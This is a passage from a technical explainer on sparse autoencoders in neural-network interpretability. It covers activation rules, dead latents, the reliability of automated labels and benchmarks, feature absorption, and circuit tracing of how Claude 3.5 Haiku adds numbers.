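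They chose this example because Arabic script is easy to recognise automatically. For a broader comparison, one of the researchers scored latents and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents, taken over different parts of their range, and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. Scores from a single annotator on the team are weak evidence, but the gap is very large.

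In a substitution test, the 4,096 latents recovered 79 percent of the loss, and an SAE with 131,072 latents and a weak penalty recovered 94.5 percent. Both figures use a baseline that sets the MLP activations to zero, which Bricken and colleagues think makes such percentages overestimates.

### Better rules for choosing active latents

Most later designs change the rule that decides which latents may be active. One of the simplest, TopK, keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Since k controls sparsity directly, the loss needs no L1 penalty, which removes the cause of shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied TopK to OpenAI's models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). With the same number of active latents, it also reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU with L1.

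TopK uses the same number of latents for every activation, however simple or complicated the activation is. BatchTopK instead fixes the total for a batch of activations, so some can use more latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so that a latent's value doesn't depend on which other activations are in the batch. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves any value above it unchanged. Separate thresholds suit latents with different typical strengths, and JumpReLU avoids shrinkage if the penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their values.

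Suppose four latents have the encoder outputs 5, 3, 1 and 0.2 for one activation, and 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for another:

| Rule | Kept for the first activation | Kept for the second |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 3, 1, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | 5, 3 | 0.9, 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, with an average of 2 | 5, 3, 1 | 0.9 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds 2, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5 | 5, 3, 1 | 0.3 |

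Large SAEs tend to replace general latents with many specialised ones. Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, are designed to counter this. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) trained one with 51,200 latents in three groups. It has to rebuild the activation from the first 6,144 latents alone, from the first 20,480, and from all of them. The first group has no specialised latents to rely on, so it has to cover the general features.

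It is hard to say which design is best. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK improves reconstruction over TopK but had mixed results against JumpReLU on the language model Gemma-2-2B. They also describe an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4 percent of the features with k = 20 but only 23.4 percent with k = 50. Allowing more latents to be active can therefore make them much worse, and nobody knows the right k for a real network.

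Reconstruction error can't reveal the right k either. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. For rare latents, the average fell from 64.5 to 49.7 percent as k rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. The main reason is that at a larger k, many latents are only just among the k largest, so a small change in wording can switch them off. For some latents this may be correct, since a feature can depend on the exact words. The result also might not apply to much rarer latents. "Rare" here means active on 0.5 to 5 percent of activations, while the latents of Bricken and colleagues were typically active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens.

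Gao and colleagues give an extreme case in which good reconstruction is useless. An SAE with k = 1 and unlimited latents could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly and be as sparse as possible, but it would explain no more than the lookup table for the odd-or-even task did.

### Dead latents

During training, some latents stop activating on any input. These dead latents usually stay dead because a latent with a value of zero has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change its weights. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. They found that without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents could die, which wastes computation and makes the reconstruction worse.

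Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling. At four points in training, they picked activations that the SAE reconstructed poorly and reset the dead latents to point toward those activations. They gave the reset latents small encoder weights to disturb the other latents as little as possible. In their main SAE, 168 of the 4,096 latents still ended up dead, and another 292 were active on fewer than one passage in a million.

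Gao and colleagues instead added a second loss term, which trains the dead latents to predict the error left by the active ones. They also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. With both changes, only 7 percent of latents were dead even in their largest SAE, which had 16 million. The extra loss term isn't always enough for very sparse SAEs. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used the same kind of term on a weather-forecasting network and found that SAEs with a low k took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never revived them all.

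### Can automated labels be trusted?

Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so most researchers use a method that OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023. One language model sees passages that activate a latent and writes a label, and a second model uses the label to make predictions. There are several ways to score these predictions:

- **Simulation:** the model predicts how strongly the latent responds to each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
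- **Detection:** the model decides which passages activate the latent at all. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- **Fuzzing:** the model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the label.
- **Purity:** the model rates how clearly each passage fits the label, and the score is high if the passages that activate the latent most are also the ones that fit.

A label's score depends heavily on the passages used to test it. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" gets a high simulation score because it covers every case where the latent is active, and random passages contain few other uses of "stop". The test has to include near misses such as "bus stop" to show that the label is too broad. In the grading scheme of Lamsiyah and colleagues, a label is weakly supported if it rests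 only on selected examples that activate the latent, moderately supported if it predicts new positive and negative examples, and more strongly supported if it also predicts near misses correctly and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

Even a correct label may reveal little about the network. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the resulting network's activations. Its latents had a higher median automated score than those from the trained network, mainly because many of them responded to a single token, which is easy to describe and predict. Human raters, however, gave higher scores to the trained network's latents. When a language model used each label to guess which tokens the latent makes more likely, its median accuracy was 74 percent for the trained network and 50 percent, the same as chance, for the shuffled one.

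The scores are also unstable. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues reported how much they depend on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the labels, the wording of the labels and the design of the SAE. For Pythia-160M, the appendix divides the resulting variation in scores as follows, in percent:

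| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 38 | 60 | 48 | 24 |
| Random draw of examples | 50 | 20 | 11 | 63 |
| Labelling model | 5 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Wording of the label | 4 | 8 | 29 | 7 |
| SAE design | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The main text gives somewhat different figures, such as 59 percent for the random draw under simulation. The SAE's design, which researchers usually want to compare, hardly matters. Its largest share for Apertus-8B was 15 percent, under detection.

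Some of this variation is legitimate, since a latent for legal terms should score differently on court records and on program code. The three SAE designs might also be about equally easy to interpret. The effect of the random draw is harder to justify. One latent received nearly identical labels in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

The average scores were also unstable. Over some 240 latents from the same SAE, the mean simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, while the means of the three SAE designs differed by only about 0.15. If the random errors in the latents' scores were independent, they would largely cancel out over 240 latents, so something must have shifted many scores at once, perhaps the test passages. The prompt in the appendix also specifies one prediction per passage, although the study defines simulation token by token,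 and having fewer predictions to correlate would make the scores noisier. The instability may therefore be partly specific to this set-up, which also used only one scoring model and one layer of each network.

Still, the result matters to anyone who selects latents by their scores. When latents were scored by simulation, detection or purity, the ten best in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as little as two random selections would. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several draws before comparing SAEs. The same precaution makes sense before relying on a single latent, for example to monitor a model for deception.

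## Do sparse autoencoders find the features a network uses?

A latent can have a convincing label and still not correspond to any feature of the network. Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers can't check latents against one directly. They have instead created synthetic activations with known features, compared trained SAEs with partly random ones, trained the same SAE several times, and checked latents against concepts that people annotated.

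### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. They built each activation by adding about 20 of these at varying strengths. Then they trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time. Both numbers matched the synthetic data, which nobody can arrange for a real network. Earlier tests of this kind typically used SAEs with only about twice as many latents as dimensions, which is an easier problem.

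They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. They counted a true feature as recovered if at least one decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, which means an angle of less than 37 degrees.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, so the problem was solvable. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of 3,200.

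In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs now explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 9 percent of features here account for nearly 60 percent of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can get a decent reconstruction score while missing most of the features.

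Korznikov and colleagues describe 71 percent as high, but their SAEs explain 85 percent of the variance in a real language model, so their SAEs may have fitted the artificial data poorly. Results on a second set of artificial data, SynthSAEBench, make poor fit a less likely explanation for the poor recovery of true features. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 both explained about 89 or 90 percent of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for the TopK SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE.

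The objection that artificial data may not resemble real activations is harder to answer. The main experiment used independent features in random directions, and real features probably have neither property. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only make the task harder. TopK again came first on SynthSAEBench, where features form hierarchies. But TopK had no special advantage on a real language model, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that it succeeded earlier because the data was simplified. If so, the other three designs may also have failed because of the simplified data.

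### SAEs that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while keeping some of the weights random. One baseline has a frozen random encoder, and another has a frozen random decoder. In a third, the decoder directions can move during training, but their cosine similarity with their random starting directions must stay at least 0.8. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has found real features, these SAEs should score much worse than ordinary ones.

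The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. The probing score measures how accurately a single latent detects a concept such as sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. Causal editing replaces some latent values for one word with those for another, such as replacing values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then give Japan as the country Paris is in, but still give French as the language spoken there.

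| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated labels were also nearly as accurate for the decoder close to its random start (0.88) as for the fully trained SAE (0.90).

These results raise doubts about SAEs, but the claim that random baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because it uses the best baseline for each score and no single baseline does well on all of them. In significance tests across three layers of two models, the trained SAEs were better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

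The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. Training can therefore give a latent a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with a real feature, the baseline still scored 0.68 on causal editing.

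Freezing the decoder is also a limited test of label and probing scores, because these depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines that, and it was still trained. The SAE with a random encoder is the better comparison for these scores, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30 percent of its latents had label scores above 0.7.

The causal editing score averages the share of intended changes that happen and the share of other facts that stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One baseline on Llama explained no variance and probed at chance, but still scored 0.485. We can therefore learn almost nothing about SAEs from the small gaps between trained SAEs and baselines in these two cases.

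Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself. Their case is strongest against reconstruction as a measure. One SAE they trained reached an explained variance of 0.80 in the first 5 percent of training steps, when most decoder directions were still close to where they started, and finished at 0.86.

Heap and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that SAEs find features even in untrained transformers. This fits the earlier experiment in which Bricken and colleagues shuffled a network's weights and still got high label scores. An untrained network still carries information about its input, so a latent can represent that information accurately without being evidence of a learned computation.

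### Splitting and absorption

One specific failure is feature splitting, in which an SAE has several narrow latents where one would expect a general one, such as latents for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics. Another is feature absorption, in which the general latent exists but doesn't activate on some inputs it should cover. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S. It doesn't activate on "short" because the SAE also has a latent for that word, which activates instead.

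A small example shows why training produces such gaps. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for everything else about the word "short". A batch of text contains "short" once, with activation (1, 1), and nine other S words, each with activation (1, 0). An SAE with two latents can rebuild all ten activations exactly in two ways. In both, the first latent has direction (1, 0). If the second has direction (0, 1), both latents are active on "short" with a value of 1. If the second has direction (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild "short" by itself with a value of 1.41, and the "starts with S" latent is inactive.

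| | S latent active on "short" | S latent silent on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of all latent values in the batch | 11 | 10.4 |
| Sum of the two latents' lengths over the batch | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty, which depends on the sum of the latent values. Under TopK, absorption lets another latent be active. In both cases, someone who labels the S latent from the passages where it is active would see nine S words and no sign of the exception.

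Absorption doesn't remove anything from the reconstruction, because the direction of the "short" latent includes the S direction. Splitting is also often easy to defend, because algebra and geometry are real topics and a network may well represent both. But absorption makes an inactive latent poor evidence that its feature is absent, so it is risky to rely on a single latent to flag a feature. Jin and colleagues report that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of SAEs in 2024.

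C²R, the remedy that Jin and colleagues propose, relies on the last row of the table. It computes each latent's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over the whole batch. Without absorption, the S latent has ten values of 1, so its length is 3.16, and the other latent's length is 1, for a total of 4.16. With absorption, the lengths are 3 and 1.41, for a total of 4.41. Adding this total to the loss therefore discourages absorption.

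C²R weights the penalty by how similar the two decoder directions are, because an unweighted penalty would merge unrelated features. The penalty also works only if the general feature appears often enough without the specific one. If the batch had one other S word instead of nine, the two sums would be equal. The mathematical condition for the penalty to work held for 88 percent of the absorption pairs in the SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained.

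C²R was tested on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active, and the training was repeated five times. The reconstruction score here measures how close the model's output probabilities stay to the original when the reconstruction replaces the activation. OrtSAE is an earlier design that penalises latents with similar directions.

| SAE | Absorption rate | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
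| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 |

C²R removes about two thirds of the absorption without worsening reconstruction, although its lead over OrtSAE is within the variation between runs. Matryoshka SAEs nearly halve the remaining absorption, with a reconstruction score 0.003 lower. Jin and colleagues count the lower score against them, but the gap is small compared with the reduction in absorption. The experiment provides little evidence about splitting, which was rare to begin with; the number of latents per concept fell from 1.10 to 1.04. Less absorption also does not guarantee that an SAE finds more of the true features. On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest recovery of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested.

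### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If an SAE found the network's own features, retraining it from different random weights should give the same set of latents in a different order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that retraining does not give the same set.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) measured the disagreement in two ways. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M and paired the latents of different runs by the similarity of their decoder directions. The average cosine similarity of the pairs was 0.81. Then, for each activation, they divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either. The average was 0.40. With 40 active latents per run, the two runs had about 23 in common.

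Even two SAEs with identical dictionaries can disagree about which latents are active. In the earlier example with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), there were two exact ways to rebuild the activation (0.6, 0.8), and an encoder could use either. Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs must nearly agree if the reconstruction error is small, the data are varied enough, and the dictionary D satisfies

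(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ and for every list of values z on the latents that are active on any two observed activations. Roughly, this means that latents which occur together must have directions close to right angles. The example violates the condition, because the values 0.6, 0.8 and −1 give a reconstruction of exactly zero.

They made three successive changes to the TopK design. The first lets latents take negative values, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The second penalises violations of the condition above. The third replaces the encoder with one that refines its output in five steps. DINOv2 is an image model.

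| SAE | Overlap of active latents, Pythia-160M | Overlap, DINOv2 | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.166 |
| With negative values | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.148 |

On the language model, allowing negative values without the other changes gave the best agreement, and adding the penalty undid part of the gain. On the image model, the improvement came from the penalty. The version with all three changes reconstructed best on both models but agreed with itself least. On artificial data, its overlap was almost perfect, at 0.997 against 0.11 for TopK. That comparison was unfair to TopK because the data contained features with negative strengths. A TopK SAE can represent these only by using a second latent that points the opposite way.

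Huang and colleagues had found a similar conflict between reconstruction and stability when they paraphrased texts. They also tested a fix that trains the SAE to keep its active latents ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. It made rare latents 8.8 percentage points more likely to stay active, with little effect on reconstruction. The fix addresses stability across wordings, so two training runs could still learn different latents.

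Two descriptions at different levels of detail can both be true, like the bit flip and the count of ones, so Nelson and colleagues are too strict when they argue that two SAEs that suggest different mechanisms can't both be correct. A dictionary can also be useful without being unique. A latent that reliably picks out Arabic script can help someone find or suppress Arabic text, even if the next run doesn't produce the same latent. But stability across runs is necessary for the stronger claim that the latents are the network's own units, though not sufficient, since every run could produce the same wrong latents.

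Leask and colleagues (2025) rejected that stronger claim in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. According to Jin and colleagues' summary of their findings, splitting increases with scale, and the narrow latents still point in much the same direction as the general latent they came from. This makes it hard to say which dictionary size is right, and it means that counting latents does not give the number of features in the network.

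### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Whether any of these repairs is an improvement depends on the tests. Most researchers use SAEBench, which combines reconstruction measures such as loss recovered with several tests of what the latents are good for. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of the latter:

- **Sparse probing:** how well a classifier that sees only a few latents can detect a concept, on 5 datasets.
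- **sae-probes:** the same idea with 113 datasets and more carefully tuned classifiers.
- **Automated labels:** whether a language model can use a label to predict when the latent is active.
- **RAVEL:** the causal editing test with Paris and Tokyo.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** whether switching off the latents for gender, say, corrects a classifier trained on data in which all doctors are men.
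- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** whether switching off the latents for one class, such as a profession, damages the classifier for that class and spares the others.

He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. He used the spread in scores to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be for their difference to be statistically reliable.

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
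|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the TPP test, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. In probing, Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between trained SAEs and the best baseline, which is less than the smallest reliable difference on that test. Averaging over three seeds, as they did, reduces the noise, but the test may still be too noisy to reveal a real advantage.

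SCR and TPP can rank worse SAEs above better ones, which is a more serious problem than noise. With 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, so a barely trained SAE would score higher than a finished one. On artificial data, SCR with many latents correlated negatively with how well the SAE had recovered the true features. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs. The results that Jin and colleagues and Nelson and colleagues report on these tests therefore deserve little weight.

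Chanin then compared SAEs that differed only slightly, which is the comparison researchers usually want to make. He trained four Matryoshka variants from three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven showed differences between the variants larger than chance would explain: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL. On several of the others, each seed produced a different winner. The rankings from different tests were also almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs that differed a great deal. The variants may have been about equally good, in which case a good test should not separate them.

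A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. RAVEL is among the most repeatable tests, yet an SAE whose decoder stayed close to random scored as well on it as a trained one. Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features because the test needs a real language model.

An SAE with a good average label score could still have poor labels for the latents that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that most label scores weight every latent equally, although a few latents account for a disproportionate share of the total activation. They define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the sum of all latent values. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that were active most often accounted for a median of 7.8 percent of this sum, and for over 30 percent in some SAEs. Across hundreds of SAEs, the most dominant latents were harder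 to interpret and more often had near-duplicates. However, a large value does not always mean a large effect on the output, so it isn't clear how much of the network's behaviour depends on these latents.

### Comparison with concepts that people annotated

Researchers can check SAEs against human annotations instead of labels written by a language model. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds with annotated attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes with annotated objects. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute, they chose up to three latents that together were active on as many images with the attribute, and as few without it, as possible.

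On the bird photographs, every SAE for CLIP scored well below a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the annotations. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs only partly captured in individual latents.

Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. If a bird's breast changes from plain to spotted, the latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. As TopK SAEs grew to 2,048 latents, they matched the annotations on the original photographs better, but their score on the edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. Some latents in the larger SAEs were presumably responding to something that usually accompanies the attribute, perhaps the species of bird. Moderate sizes gave the best balance between the two tests.

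Both scores were clearly lower for an SAE with untrained weights, and the score on edited pairs was almost zero. Of three older measures, one hardly distinguished trained from untrained SAEs, one failed to distinguish them on the bird photographs, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score. So it is possible to design a test that random weights fail. But a fully untrained SAE is a much easier baseline to beat than the partly random ones of Korznikov and colleagues, and it would be useful to know how those would score on the edited pairs.

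Even a good SAE may match human annotations poorly, because the model may not use the attributes that people annotated. The attributes are ones people find useful for describing birds, but an image model may tell species apart by textures that nobody has named. The linear probe shows that the model's activations contain the annotated attributes, but not that the model uses them.

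## Can sparse features explain a whole computation?

Even a perfect SAE would identify only a network's variables, not the rules that relate them. Suppose a language model completes "36+59=" with 95, and latents for "ends in 6", "ends in 9" and "ends in 5" are active. The model might have added the last digits. It could also have memorised the answer, in which case the "ends in 5" latent would only reflect that memorised answer. These two explanations differ in which latents influence which others.

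### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues developed an early method for finding these influences. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M. Each activation x is exactly the sum of the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and an error ε, so they could treat the latents and the errors as parts of the model without changing what it computes.

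One of their tasks was to choose the right verb form. After "The teacher" the model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". Let m be log P(are) − log P(is). A latent's effect is the change in m after an interchange intervention that gives it, on "The teacher", the value it has on "The teachers". A separate run for each latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect:

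change in m ≈ (slope of m with respect to the latent) × (new value − old value)

One backward pass gives the slopes for all latents at once. A latent's slope can change between its old value and its new one, so the researchers used the slopes at ten points along the way. They kept the latents and error terms with large effects and estimated the connections between them in a similar way.

To test a circuit, they set each node outside it to that node's average value. Circuits of fewer than 100 latents and error terms kept most of the model's preference for the correct verb, but keeping half of that preference took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison favours the circuits with error terms, because each error term counts as one node but has as many dimensions as the activation. Without the error terms for the residual stream, the model did much worse.

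The circuit examined in detail handles sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". It has 86 nodes and keeps only 21 percent of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others mark the end of the clause "that the managers like", where the model moves the information about the subject and uses it to promote the matching verb form.

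### Transcoders

MLP layers make it hard to turn such effects into general rules. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that an SAE latent usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. For example, a single neuron might compute ReLU(u + v − 1) from two latents u and v. If v is 0, raising u from 0 to 1 doesn't change the output, but if v is 1, the same change raises the output by 1. The effect of u measured on one input may therefore be wrong for another.

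A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it uses a few active latents to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. If we ignore attention and the rescaling of the residual stream, a latent in one layer affects a latent in a later layer only by adding its decoder direction to the stream. The strength of this connection is the dot product of that direction with the later latent's encoder weights, and it is the same for every input. For example, if the direction is (1, 0.5) and the encoder weights are (0.4, 0.2), the strength is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

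This doesn't seem to make transcoders less accurate than SAEs. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares them with otherwise identical SAEs at six points in an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. With the same number of active latents, the transcoders approximated the MLP output as well as the SAEs or slightly better.

### Building a replacement model

Models often repeat or amplify the same information in many successive layers, and separate transcoders need a new latent each time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder instead. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, then the latent values a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

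a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a₁ + W_dec,2→ℓ a₂ + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty of λ tanh(c‖w‖a) for each latent, where a is the latent's value and w contains all its decoder directions. The tanh function levels off at 1, so raising an already large value adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of active latents than the L1 penalty is.

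Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with the transcoder, while keeping the original attention layers, gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80 percent, so agreement on ordinary text could well be higher. The test is also strict, because an error in an early layer affects everything after it. Even so, the replacement is clearly not accurate enough to stand in for the model.

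To study a single prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They add the missing error y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ back at every layer and token, and fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of the stream at their values in the original model. The outputs now match the original model's exactly, but this is no evidence for the explanation. A transcoder with no active latents would also produce an exact match, because the error terms would contain the whole output of every MLP layer.

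### What an edge means

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from a latent s to a latent t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the value of s, and w(s→t) adds up every path from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. If s has a value of 3 and w is 0.5, the edge weight is 1.5. If the other edges into t have weights of −0.4 and 0.3, the total is 1.4, which is also the value of t if it exceeds the JumpReLU threshold. The edges into a latent thus fully account for its value on this prompt, although some of them may come from error terms.

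Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph:

1. Replace each edge weight with its absolute value, and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting table A.
2. Add up the influence along paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. For example, if an output token gets 60 percent of its input from X, and X gets half of its input from Y, this path gives Y an influence of 0.3 on the output.
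3. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output, and keep the top ones that together account for about 80 percent of it.
4. Among the remaining edges, keep those that account for about 98 percent of the influence.

This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The researchers then group similar latents by hand into "supernodes". On a prompt about an acronym, for instance, they combined three latents for the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered.

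### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because researchers can run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly when each latent is active. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains these steps:

1. At each number, some latents represent its last digit and others its exact or approximate size.
2. At the equals sign, "lookup" latents respond to combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9.
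3. The lookup latent for 6 and 9 activates a latent for sums that end in 5. Separately, the latents for approximate size activate latents for a sum near 92.
4. Together, these activate a latent for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

The lookup latents are necessary because a latent can't detect a sum in one step. Its input before the nonlinearity is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the latent is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, those two inputs are positive, so its input for 1+3 or 2+4 must also be positive, and it will respond to a wrong sum.

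To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the values of a group of latents in the original model while keeping the attention patterns fixed. Reversing the latents for "ends in 6" suppressed the whole last-digit pathway but left the latents for a sum near 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the latents for approximate size had the opposite effect, leaving the last-digit pathway intact. These results are good evidence for two separate pathways, but they don't confirm every detail. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 in the last place would have given 92.

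Some of the agreement is also automatic. With attention fixed, one latent's direct effect on another is almost certain to match the graph, because both come from the same weights. The later effects, especially those on the model's answer, are the informative results. For many interventions, the researchers chose the layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to set latents to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect.

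None of the steps in this account carries a one, which fits the earlier evidence that Llama 3.1 8B adds without a carry variable. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model combines several heuristics rather than following a single coherent procedure. They also mislabeled one latent at first. Based on ordinary text examples, they thought it detected sums ending in 5, but it was a lookup latent for 6 and 9.

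*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion study, includes a test closer to an interchange intervention. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce this answer. The graph also contains such a direct link, so the model apparently uses both routes.

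### How much do the graphs leave out?

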